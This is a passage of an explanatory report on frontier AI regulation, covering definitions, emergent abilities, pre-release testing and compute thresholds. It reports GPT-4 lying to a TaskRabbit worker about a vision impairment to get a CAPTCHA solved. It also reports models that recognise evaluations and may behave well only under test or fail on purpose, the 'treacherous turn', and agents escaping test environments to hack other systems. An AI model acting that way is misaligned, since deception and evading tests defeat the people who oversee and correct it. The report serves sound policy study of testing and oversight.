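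| California's SB 53 | Out | Out unless its own training exceeds the threshold | In if its training exceeded the threshold | In if its training exceeded the threshold |
| World Internet Conference report | In if it leads its field | In if it matches the leaders | Probably out, unless new tools make it more capable | In |

None of the three legal definitions covers the narrow toxin model, although an experiment with such a model was part of the original case for regulating frontier AI. Distillation exposes a more pressing gap in California's definition, because it lets a developer reach high capability with little compute of its own. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in the bill it passed in 2025 by also covering some models distilled from frontier models.

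The World Internet Conference definition handles these cases more flexibly, but a developer could not be sure whether a planned model would fall under it. That uncertainty is acceptable in a non-binding expert report, but a law with fines needs a clearer boundary, which helps explain why legislators went back to compute.

### How new the category was

The phrase "frontier AI" was at least five years old in 2023, but its use for a class of models was new. The danger-based definition largely renamed an older idea. Dewey's "hazardous" AI development and Chesterman's "uncontainable" systems were also defined by what might go wrong, and both were part of designs for international institutions. *Frontier AI Regulation* made the idea more precise by limiting it to foundation models and naming particular abilities testers could look for.

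The relative definition is more plausibly a new idea, though this judgment is provisional. None of the earlier designs for international institutions selected models by comparing them with the best existing ones, and the European Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use.

The new models probably made this definition possible. In 2018, CIO Magazine's example of cutting-edge AI was a DeepMind program that played Go. No one could sensibly rank that program against a translation system, so the frontier of AI was the best result on each separate task. Once a single model could translate, write code and answer exam questions, people could compare models across many tasks and speak of the most capable ones, and a regulator could write a rule for them.

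## Unpredictable capabilities as an argument for testing models

A definition of frontier AI settles which models a regulator might examine, but it does not explain why anyone should examine them before release instead of waiting for signs of trouble. *Frontier AI Regulation* took its main reason from research on language models. It calls this reason the Unexpected Capabilities Problem, and the argument built on it has four steps:

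1. As developers train larger models, the models gain abilities that nobody could have forecast from smaller ones.
2. Some of these abilities may be dangerous.
3. Harm may be irreversible once a model is out, because other people can copy it or reproduce what it does.
4. Developers should therefore test each new model before releasing it, even if they have no particular reason to suspect it.

The leaks and imitations in the previous section support the third step. The second step was largely an inference in 2023, because researchers had seen only harmless abilities, such as arithmetic, appear suddenly. Most of the dispute has been about the first step.

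### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is an equation that relates a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, to the resources that went into training it. OpenAI's formula for GPT-4 used training compute alone. A more common version, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use as their starting point, separates the size of the model from the amount of data:

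L(p, d) = ε + ζ/p^ι + η/d^κ

Here p is the number of parameters and d is the amount of training text. Researchers find the other values by fitting the curve to experiments. The constant ε is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, the second term is the extra error from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little text. If ι were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in parameters would halve the second term. Because the gains shrink in this regular way, OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss from much smaller models.

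Even fitting a scaling law takes some care. Two influential studies reached different conclusions about whether parameters should grow faster than data, and developers who followed the earlier one trained their models on too little text. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law to models of only 4 to 34 million parameters and varied the training settings, such as how strongly each example changes the weights. They could see no law when they tried four combinations of settings for each model size, but got an accurate one when they tried 256.

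A model's average performance can improve predictably even when its performance on particular tasks does not. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compared this to the weather, where a season's average temperature is easier to predict than a given day's. Three-digit addition makes up a tiny share of all text, so a model could go from failing at it to doing it reliably without any visible change in the overall loss.

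### Abilities that appeared with size

Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, published their paper in February 2022. Their clearest example was three-digit addition. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1 per cent of sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8 per cent right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80 per cent right. Someone who had only the small models would have had little reason to expect that the largest could add.

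That June, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases and defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. As models get larger, performance stays close to random guessing up to some point and then climbs well above it. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

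Another of their cases is stronger evidence of unpredictability, because experts tried to explain a failure and got it wrong. The task, Word in Context, tests whether a model can tell when a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance in the standard one-example test. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, and recommended building a large model of a different kind. Scale alone turned out to be enough, since Google's PaLM later did better than chance with much the same basic design, trained with about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

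Wei and colleagues also considered causes other than model size. On 14 tasks, a version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than chance, while two older models with 137 and 175 billion did not, perhaps because PaLM's training data was better. They also warned that risks, such as inadvertent deception and harmful content, could emerge in the same way as abilities.

Both papers predate ChatGPT, so the evidence for the first step of the argument came from language models of the GPT-3 and PaLM generation. Policymakers could have used this evidence a year before most of them did.

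### The objection that the jumps come from the scoring

The main challenge came from Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), whose *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* appeared on 28 April 2023, ten weeks before *Frontier AI Regulation*. They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. Models produce text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens and a model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p^10.

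| Chance that each token is right (p) | Chance that all ten are right (p^10) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |

The last column falls steadily as p rises. The middle column barely changes at first and then rises sharply, even though nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Real mistakes depend on one another, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged, but the simple calculation produced curves much like the published ones.

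They tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored the same answers by the number of corrections each needed, rather than as simply right or wrong, most of the suddenness disappeared. They also used many more questions, and found that even the smallest models did better than chance. A short test can miss a weak ability, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts has about a 90 per cent chance of scoring zero on a hundred questions.

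In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, two measures accounted for more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities. One gives credit only for an exact match, the other only for choosing the correct option. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced the same kind of sudden rise in image-processing networks that improved smoothly, by counting only the images that a network reconstructed to within a fixed error.

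An article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, suggested that the result might put this worry about AI to rest. The paper itself said only that some claimed abilities appeared to be mirages, and expressly did not claim that language models could have no emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the paper did not explain away the whole phenomenon.

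*Frontier AI Regulation* gave two replies in an appendix. One was that all-or-nothing measures are often the ones that matter. People want to know how often a self-driving car crashes, and whether the answer to a mathematical problem is right. Such a measure also matters for a dangerous ten-step task if one mistake ruins the result. But this reply supports only the claim that the jumps are sudden, not that they are unpredictable. If a model has an independent chance p of getting each step right, a developer that can predict p can also predict p^10, the chance of getting all ten right.

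The more important reply for the argument is that, even if some smooth measure would have predicted the jump, researchers often do not know beforehand which one to use. For the problem 12 × 12, an answer of 145 is off by only one, while an answer of 24 is far off but results from a single mistake, adding instead of multiplying. Two reasonable measures would rank these answers in opposite orders and might give different forecasts of when a larger model will succeed. Wei and colleagues had already met a similar difficulty on six BIG-Bench tasks. The loss on the correct answers improved even while small models scored close to chance, but this did not let them calculate when the scores would rise sharply.

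### Attempts to forecast abilities

Since 2023, researchers have tried to find out how much of this unpredictability better methods can remove. One approach is to predict performance from a model's loss instead of its size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models of different sizes on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did equally well on twelve sets of tasks, whatever their size. On eight of these, performance improved from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems, the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

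On the exam questions, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which is a continuous quantity, so the scoring rule cannot fully explain the threshold. A developer that has already seen the threshold can tell from the loss when another model of the same kind will cross it. But if all of a developer's models still have a loss above 2.2, their performance is flat, and the developer cannot tell from it where the threshold lies.

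The three critics from 2023 later helped explain why such scores are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced how a multiple-choice score is calculated. On one science test, the probability a model gave to the correct answer, out of all possible outputs, rose in close step with compute for about 90 per cent of the questions. When they compared that answer only with the other listed options, the figure fell to about 40 per cent. To predict the score, a forecaster must also know how the probability of each wrong option will change. A continuous measure did not solve this problem, so changing the measure is a less general solution than the 2023 paper had suggested.

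Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to predict when an ability will appear by studying models that don't yet have it. They fine-tuned these models, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task. Fine-tuning made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in weaker ones still. They measured this shift for different numbers of examples, fitted a curve, and extended it back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. In some cases they correctly predicted that an ability would appear in a model trained with up to four times as much compute. This is better than guessing, but the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was much larger, at roughly 65 times as much compute if the usual estimates are right.

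Capabilities look more predictable in trends across many developers' models. Ruan (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied about a hundred public models and found that a few underlying factors explained most differences in their scores. Several supposedly emergent abilities then followed smooth S-shaped curves that could be predicted from smaller models alone. GPT-4's performance as an agent could also be predicted from simpler tests.

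Success of this kind is far from universal. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 per cent. On the rest, performance jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as models improved overall. The pattern could also change with the details of the experiment. One test of common sense produced a smooth curve for one research group and an irregular one for another.

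Chance may account for some of the irregularity. Developers start training from random weights, and *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that otherwise identical models can end up in two separate groups, those that have learned a task and those that have not. The split remained under a continuous measure of performance. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) traced similar jumps during training to the moment when a model learns which earlier words to attend to. It used models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts for each size. If frontier models behave the same way, larger ones are more likely to learn a given task, but a developer that trains a single very expensive model cannot be sure that it will.

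Researchers can sometimes predict such a jump by examining the inside of the model. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random start. One internal component formed before the models learned to continue repeated patterns, and the time it formed predicted almost perfectly the order in which the models would gain that ability. The warning typically came about 15 per cent of the training run before the ability appeared. In another setting, though, the component also formed in all ten models that Howe had prevented from gaining the ability, so Howe had to combine it with other signs to avoid false alarms.

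This work suggests that Schaeffer and colleagues were right about many of the early examples, but that the stronger claim, that emergence is only a matter of measurement, is wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work, reaches much the same conclusion. The first step of the argument holds in a weaker form. Developers can sometimes forecast some abilities over modest increases in compute, but they often cannot tell beforehand which abilities they will be able to forecast.

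### Abilities that nobody has looked for

All these forecasts start from an ability that someone has already named and can test. A model may also have abilities that nobody has thought to look for, even if every ability grows smoothly with scale. *Frontier AI Regulation* treats sudden and undiscovered abilities as parts of one problem. They need separate evidence, because a sudden ability is absent from smaller models, while an undiscovered one may be present in a model that people have used for years.

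Ganguli and colleagues demonstrated the difference by asking language models to predict, from short descriptions, whether defendants in Florida would be arrested again. The models had not been built for this task, and Ganguli and colleagues thought that nobody should use them for it. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63 per cent of the time, against 66 per cent for COMPAS, a commercial program made for the purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending about 2.2 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, a higher ratio than COMPAS's. Accuracy had risen smoothly with model size, but nobody knew about the ability or its bias until someone tested for them.

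People also find ways to get more out of a model after its release. The best-known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user asks the model to work through a problem step by step. Adding one sentence that asks for this can improve the answers considerably. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists other methods, including fine-tuning, giving the model a calculator or search engine, and having one model search for the prompts that work best. Some people use the term "capabilities overhang" for the gap between what a model has done so far and what it could do with such help.

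These gains can be hard to predict from earlier models. According to Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting helped with mathematical word problems only in models trained with about 10^23 FLOP or more, so a developer who tried it on a small model would have thought it useless. Ruan predicted how much this technique would help as models improved, which suggests that the effects of known methods can be forecast, but nobody can make such a forecast for a method that does not exist yet.

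Later training can matter as much as prompting. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent studies in which post-training brought out latent abilities, so that models with similar training compute performed very differently. Similarly, in the fine-tuning experiments by Snell and colleagues, some of the models that had looked no better than chance began to succeed after further training on the task, in some cases with only a few hundred examples.

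The case for testing therefore does not depend on emergence being real. Even if all the published jumps were artefacts, a developer would still not know what its model could do until someone tested it. Schaeffer and colleagues also propose finer measures and many more questions, which would make testing more thorough.

### Whether the argument undercuts testing

Unpredictability can also be an argument against relying on tests, because people who cannot foresee what a model will be able to do may not know what to test for. *Frontier AI Regulation* concedes that it is nearly impossible to test every task a foundation model might perform. It quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic saying that "You have to deploy it to a million people before you discover" some of what a model can do. It also mentions that, years after GPT-3's release, a user found that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction.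 A model may also behave differently in tests than in use.

This objection is decisive against treating a passed test as proof of safety, but much weaker against testing itself. A regulator worried mainly about a few abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, doesn't need a full list of what a model can do, because testers can look for those abilities directly. Measuring the finished model also becomes more useful when forecasts are poor. But if a model doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test, that result holds only for the conditions tested. Testers who use only plain prompts may miss what a determined user could obtain with fine-tuning and tools, so they have to try those methods themselves.

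The difficulty is greater for the third step of the argument. If harm after release is irreversible, developers should learn everything important beforehand, but wide use is one of the main ways they learn. *Frontier AI Regulation* responds by proposing that developers manage risk throughout a model's life. They would avoid large jumps in ability between model generations and assess risks before both training and release. They would then monitor how people used the model and repeat the assessment when someone discovered a significant new ability. Releasing the model to a limited group first would allow some learning at lower risk.

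Reassessing a model works best when the company has kept the weights private. Once the weights are public, a second assessment may reveal a danger that nobody can remove. The possibility of undiscovered abilities is therefore a reason for more caution about publishing weights than about offering a model through a website, even if both versions have passed the same tests.

### Older arguments from surprise

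Fear of sudden gains in AI is older than large language models. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that an AI able to improve its own design might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it so quickly that nobody could respond. Dewey's strategies for a fast takeoff addressed the same possibility. Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed. Wei and colleagues trace the general idea that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson.

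The language-model research added measurements to this tradition. Bostrom reasoned about a machine that did not exist, whereas Ganguli and colleagues could plot how well real models did arithmetic. The new abilities surprised developers who had only trained a larger network on more text, and no model had redesigned itself or hidden its intentions. Because the claim of unpredictability concerned published data, critics could check it and show that part of it was wrong, which nobody could do with a forecast about superintelligence.

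The measurements do not confirm Bostrom's argument, however, because a model that suddenly learns to add is very different from one that escapes control. An AI planning a treacherous turn would also try to pass its tests, so Bostrom's scenario is a reason to distrust good results. But a well-designed test can find an ability that appears unexpectedly in a model with no such plan.

The new evidence also changed what could trigger scrutiny. Under Wilson's 2013 treaty, developers would have had to prove their work safe only after experts found reasonable grounds for concern. If dangerous abilities can appear without warning, the lack of such grounds is not very reassuring, and a new model's greater capability is reason enough to test it. None of the earlier designs for international AI institutions had used that reasoning. It is probably the part of the 2023 case for testing that depends most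 on evidence from language models.

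## Testing models before release

Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the public can use it. In May 2023, Shevlane and colleagues described how developers, outside experts and regulators could share this work. They focused on extreme risks, such as a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Developers already tested models for racial bias, false statements and offensive language, but very few tests covered risks on that scale.

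### How the procedure works

Testers need to know what a model can do and what it tends to do. Dangerous capability evaluations test a model's abilities, of which Shevlane and colleagues list nine: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, obtaining weapons, long-term planning, building other AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. Alignment evaluations test its tendencies, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or colluding with other AI systems against people.

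A model's tendencies are harder to establish than its abilities. One successful attack in a test proves that a model can attack, but good behaviour in a thousand tests does not prove how it will behave in a new situation. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggest that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or it pursues harmful aims itself. The model does not need every ability the harm requires, because a user or hired workers can supply what it lacks.

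Before training a large model, the developer would test its earlier models and some small experimental ones to forecast what the larger model might do. It would repeat the tests at intervals during training. After a worrying result, it could pause the run, look for the cause, change the training data or methods, or settle for a smaller model.

Once training ended, the developer's staff would test the model first, since they know its design and have the fullest access. Outside researchers would explore it through a programming interface, and independent auditors would judge whether it was safe to release. The developer would then write a risk assessment and, if the results allowed, release the model to a small group before everyone else. The results would also determine how strongly the developer should protect the weights from thieves and from the model itself. Testing would continue after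 release, partly because developers keep updating their models.

Most of this was advice to companies, but Shevlane and colleagues also suggested that regulation could set a minimum time for testing and require outside audits. Eventually, a developer might need approval from an auditor or regulator before starting a risky training run.

### From a test result to permission

*Frontier AI Regulation* went further into what should follow from the results. It proposed four levels of risk, each with its own rules for release:

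| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary and some high-school questions about biology | Release the model without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but considerable uncertainty | An assistant that summarises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Release it with careful monitoring, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
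| Some severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Release it with strong safeguards, such as identity checks, banned uses and limits on fine-tuning |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it from release, protect it from theft and consider deleting it |

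The second level matters most in practice because tests are often inconclusive. The developer may release a model at this level and monitor its effects. After perhaps twelve months without clear evidence of severe risk, the model can move to the lowest level.

The paper measures a model's danger against what people could do without it. If instructions for a weapon are already easy to find, a model that repeats them adds little risk. Testers therefore need a comparison group that uses existing sources without the model. The chemistry experiment by Boiko and colleagues had no such group.

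*Frontier AI Regulation* left open who would apply the levels. Developers might do it themselves under agreed standards, or they might need a government licence, as drug manufacturers do. The paper described licences as potentially excessive for the models of 2023, but suggested that more dangerous models might need a licence for development as well as release. American aviation law sets a precedent by requiring a special certificate before anyone can test an experimental aircraft.

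### The tests of GPT-4

The first prominent case of testing before release came before either paper. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before releasing it. It gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. ARC investigated whether the model could acquire money and computing power and copy itself without human help.

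ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code, reason step by step and pass tasks to copies of itself. The tasks included a phishing attack on a particular person, installing a language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) attributes this to the model's false statements and to complex plans that broke down partway.

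In a famous exchange from these tests, GPT-4 asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer. *AI Finds A Way* points out that a person had suggested the steps and helped with them. The exchange shows that GPT-4 could invent a plausible lie, but it is weak evidence that the model could have found and hired the worker alone.

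Other experts tested whether GPT-4 could help with crime and weapons. It could explain some security flaws in short programs but was poor at writing code to exploit them. It named companies that were more likely to break American export rules, but its longer answers about weapons were often vague or wrong. One tester connected it to chemistry tools and had it find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. The tester ordered one, and it was delivered to their home even though the supplier had insisted on a university or laboratory address.

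These tests had serious limits, most of which OpenAI acknowledged. ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement about the released model would require ARC to have the final version and be able to fine-tune it. OpenAI also selected the testers, who typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and it alone decided whether to release the model.

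### Earlier plans for approval before release

American lawyers had proposed official checks on AI systems several years earlier. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer suggested an agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Developers would run the safety tests and submit the results. Certification would be voluntary, but it would limit what a company had to pay if its system caused harm. The makers and sellers of an uncertified system would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.

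Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) took the Food and Drug Administration as its model and proposed a ban instead of an incentive. Companies would not be allowed to sell certain complex and dangerous algorithms until they had shown in trials that the algorithms were safe and effective. As with medicines, approval could be limited to a particular purpose, and anyone who marketed the algorithm for a different purpose could face penalties.

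OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was closer to what happened with GPT-4. In February the company announced the 1.5-billion-parameter language model but published only a much smaller version, because it feared people would use the full model for fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August. Meanwhile, outside researchers studied whether readers believed the model's text and whether extremists could adapt it. OpenAI released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse, but it had not said beforehand what result would have stopped the release.

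The European Commission's draft AI Act of 2021 required a conformity assessment for listed high-risk uses such as recruitment. The assessment covered data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy, and in most cases the provider would carry it out itself. Tests had to suit the system's intended purpose and did not need to go beyond it.

That last provision shows what changed in 2023. If a company sells software for ranking job applicants, testers can check whether it ranks them accurately and fairly. GPT-4 has no single purpose, so its testers had to start from possible harms and try to make the model contribute to them. A model sold for writing emails might also help someone design a pathogen, and a test limited to emails would miss that. Shevlane and colleagues drew the same contrast with the draft Act, noting that a sufficiently capable model could be dangerous even in a setting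 that seems low-risk.

Passing a dangerous capability evaluation therefore means less than passing a test for an ordinary product. It shows only that the testers did not find the dangers they looked for, while the test of the recruitment software can show that the software does its job. Under the draft Act, providers also knew in advance which requirements they had to meet, whereas Shevlane and colleagues describe their list of nine dangerous abilities as non-exhaustive.

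### What an international version needs

Suppose a British institute tests an American model and a Brazilian regulator wants to rely on the result. The regulator must know that the British used a test it accepts and had enough access to the model. It also needs a rule that lets it recognise a foreign result, and the American company needs confidence that its secrets are safe. The 2023 papers dealt with each of these needs only in part:

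| Need | What the papers proposed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tests | Ho and colleagues' governance organisation and Trager and colleagues' IAIO would set common standards | Which tests to use and what result counts as a failure |
| Mutual recognition | The IAIO would certify national regulators, and certified states would ban imports only from uncertified ones | Whether a state could retest a model that another had approved |
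| Access to models | Ho and colleagues would let researchers test behaviour through a programming interface, with weights for those who study a model's internal workings | How a foreign tester would get access before release |
| Protection of secrets | Trager and colleagues would leave companies to their national regulators | How other states could check a national regulator's result |

Sharing test results creates risks. Shevlane and colleagues feared that a company that learned of a rival's strong new model might rush its own release and spend less time on safety. They suggested that companies could report only that a model had crossed a danger threshold and withhold the details until release. States could use the same method. Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities are also sensitive, because a criminal could use them on a similar model.

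*Frontier AI Regulation* deliberately left international arrangements for later. It expected countries such as the United States or Britain to act first and allies to build a common regime over time, perhaps through a standards organisation or trade agreements. It also said that existing tests were not yet standardised and relied heavily on the tester's judgement. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model and disagree, which makes it difficult for countries to accept each other's results.

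### Tests that fall behind the models

By 2026 test results were affecting how companies released their models. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out this level for its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. On tests with real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

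OpenAI's response resembled the third level in *Frontier AI Regulation*, release with strong safeguards. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's own tests of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking help, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also applied stricter limits to accounts it considered high-risk. Since the model still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, safety also depends on monitoring that catches people who keep trying.

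On 1 December the British government's AI Security Institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes attacks on Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated company network. The network had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its median cost was $168. No model had completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

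The AI Security Institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and the network had no active defenders. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the testers had intended. The result therefore shows what the models can do under favourable conditions, which may be much more than an ordinary customer could get them to do. Turning off the safeguards was still reasonable, because someone who stole the weights could do the same.

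Shanklin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". When a model succeeds in every run, the test can no longer measure further progress. Shevlane and colleagues had recommended tests with a wide range of difficulty so that testers could see a model approaching a dangerous level. Irregular's unsolved category serves that purpose for now, but the eight months between the two British results suggest that testers may not have long to prepare harder tasks.

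In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) compare a law that prescribes a particular test with one that requires models to be safe. A prescribed test is easier to enforce, but it can quickly become outdated and encourage companies to focus on passing it rather than on making their models safe. They recommend starting mainly with broad principles and close supervision, then adding more specific rules over time. This would be harder internationally, where countries might interpret a broad principle differently and would have to agree on every revision of a specific test.

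### What a passed test proves

A poor test can be worse than none if it leads a company to release a dangerous model. *Frontier AI Regulation* warned that shallow audits could give false assurance. It called for expert testers who would have enough time, money and access, and who would report their findings publicly or to a regulator. These conditions would have corrected several weaknesses in the tests of GPT-4.

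Developers can also spoil a test by training a model to pass it. Shevlane and colleagues compare doing this deliberately to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in the laboratory but exceeded them on the road. The same thing can happen by accident if test questions end up in the training data. Testers can keep some tests private, although this conflicts with the need for shared tests in an international system.

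A harder problem is that a model may recognise a test. Shevlane and colleagues included this ability in their list of nine dangerous ones, because such a model could behave well for its testers and differently afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. They measured how often a model rated a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random record of real use, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 per cent and people scored 92 per cent. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report* concluded that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, which had made reliable testing before release harder.

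A model that recognises a test may behave as it would anywhere else, or it may behave well only because it is being tested, and a good result doesn't distinguish the two cases. This weakens alignment evaluations most. Tests of ability are less affected, because a successful break-in still proves that a model can break in, even if it recognised the test, although a model could hide an ability by failing on purpose. More realistic tests would help, and so would methods for examining a model's internal workings, which Shevlane and colleagues recommended for this reason.

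### Harm before release and the call for mandatory tests

Testing before public release does not protect anyone from a model that causes harm inside the company. Shevlane and colleagues therefore suggested in 2023 that developers might need to test a model before their own engineers used it. They also warned that a badly managed test of a model's ability to spread might let it spread.

Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of AI agents getting out of test environments and hacking other systems. In its August announcement, OpenAI mentioned one attack, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and said that GPT-6 Astra was not involved. OpenAI required GPT-6 Astra to pass a new alignment evaluation before internal use, and it monitored the model's written reasoning. A legal duty to test before release would not have required either precaution, but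 the development licence in *Frontier AI Regulation* could have.

These precautions depended on the company's goodwill, as the tests of GPT-4 had. In an early survey of 51 experts that *Frontier AI Regulation* cites, 98 per cent thought that laboratories developing AGI should test for dangerous capabilities before release, and the same share favoured outside audits. But a company that delays a model bears the cost itself, while much of the benefit goes to others. Schuett and colleagues based their case for close supervision partly on this conflict of interest.

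Governments have since made testing somewhat less reliant on goodwill. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the US government had twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models within five weeks. During the same weeks, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each called in writing for regulation of the most advanced AI. Their support makes a legal duty to test models more likely, but it doesn't settle how strict the duty should be or who would do the testing.

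On 21 September 2026, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), in which a group of national leaders and ministers called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds. The first version listed leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. By the next day, the number of countries had reached 21 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*).

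The call combines the tests proposed in the 2023 papers with an international body, which most of those papers left vague, but it is not binding and names no specific tests. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Without the United States and China, the signatories have little direct authority over the companies that train the leading models. They could bar untested models from their markets, but the call does not propose this.

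A second statement followed in November. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. France, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft supported this one. However, according to The Next Web, it promises outside testing only "where appropriate", which is much weaker than the September demand.

### How new the idea was

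The 2023 proposals gave a new name to an older idea, requiring permission before release. Wilson had included permits in an international proposal in 2013, and Scherer, Tutt and the European Commission had developed domestic versions before ChatGPT appeared.

The tests themselves changed more. None of those proposals explained how to test a model with no fixed purpose for abilities its developer had not intended. OpenAI had made a start in 2019, when outsiders studied the misuse of GPT-2, a general text model, during its staged release. Shevlane and colleagues turned this practice into a systematic procedure, and *Frontier AI Regulation* attached consequences to the results. Testing general models before deployment is therefore a new application of an older idea, made in response to large language models, which have no single intended use to test.

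## Thresholds set by the computing power used in training

A requirement to test models must specify which models it covers. In 2023 the most popular rule was a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a model or its developer has certain obligations. Officials can apply this rule without judging how dangerous a model is, but compute is only loosely related to danger, and the relationship changes as developers learn to build more capable models with less compute.

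### Estimating the compute behind a model

For an ordinary language model, training compute C is roughly six times the number of parameters, N, multiplied by the number of tokens of training text, D:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

When the network processes a token during training, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. This estimate leaves out some smaller computations, but it is usually accurate enough to show whether a model is above or below a threshold.

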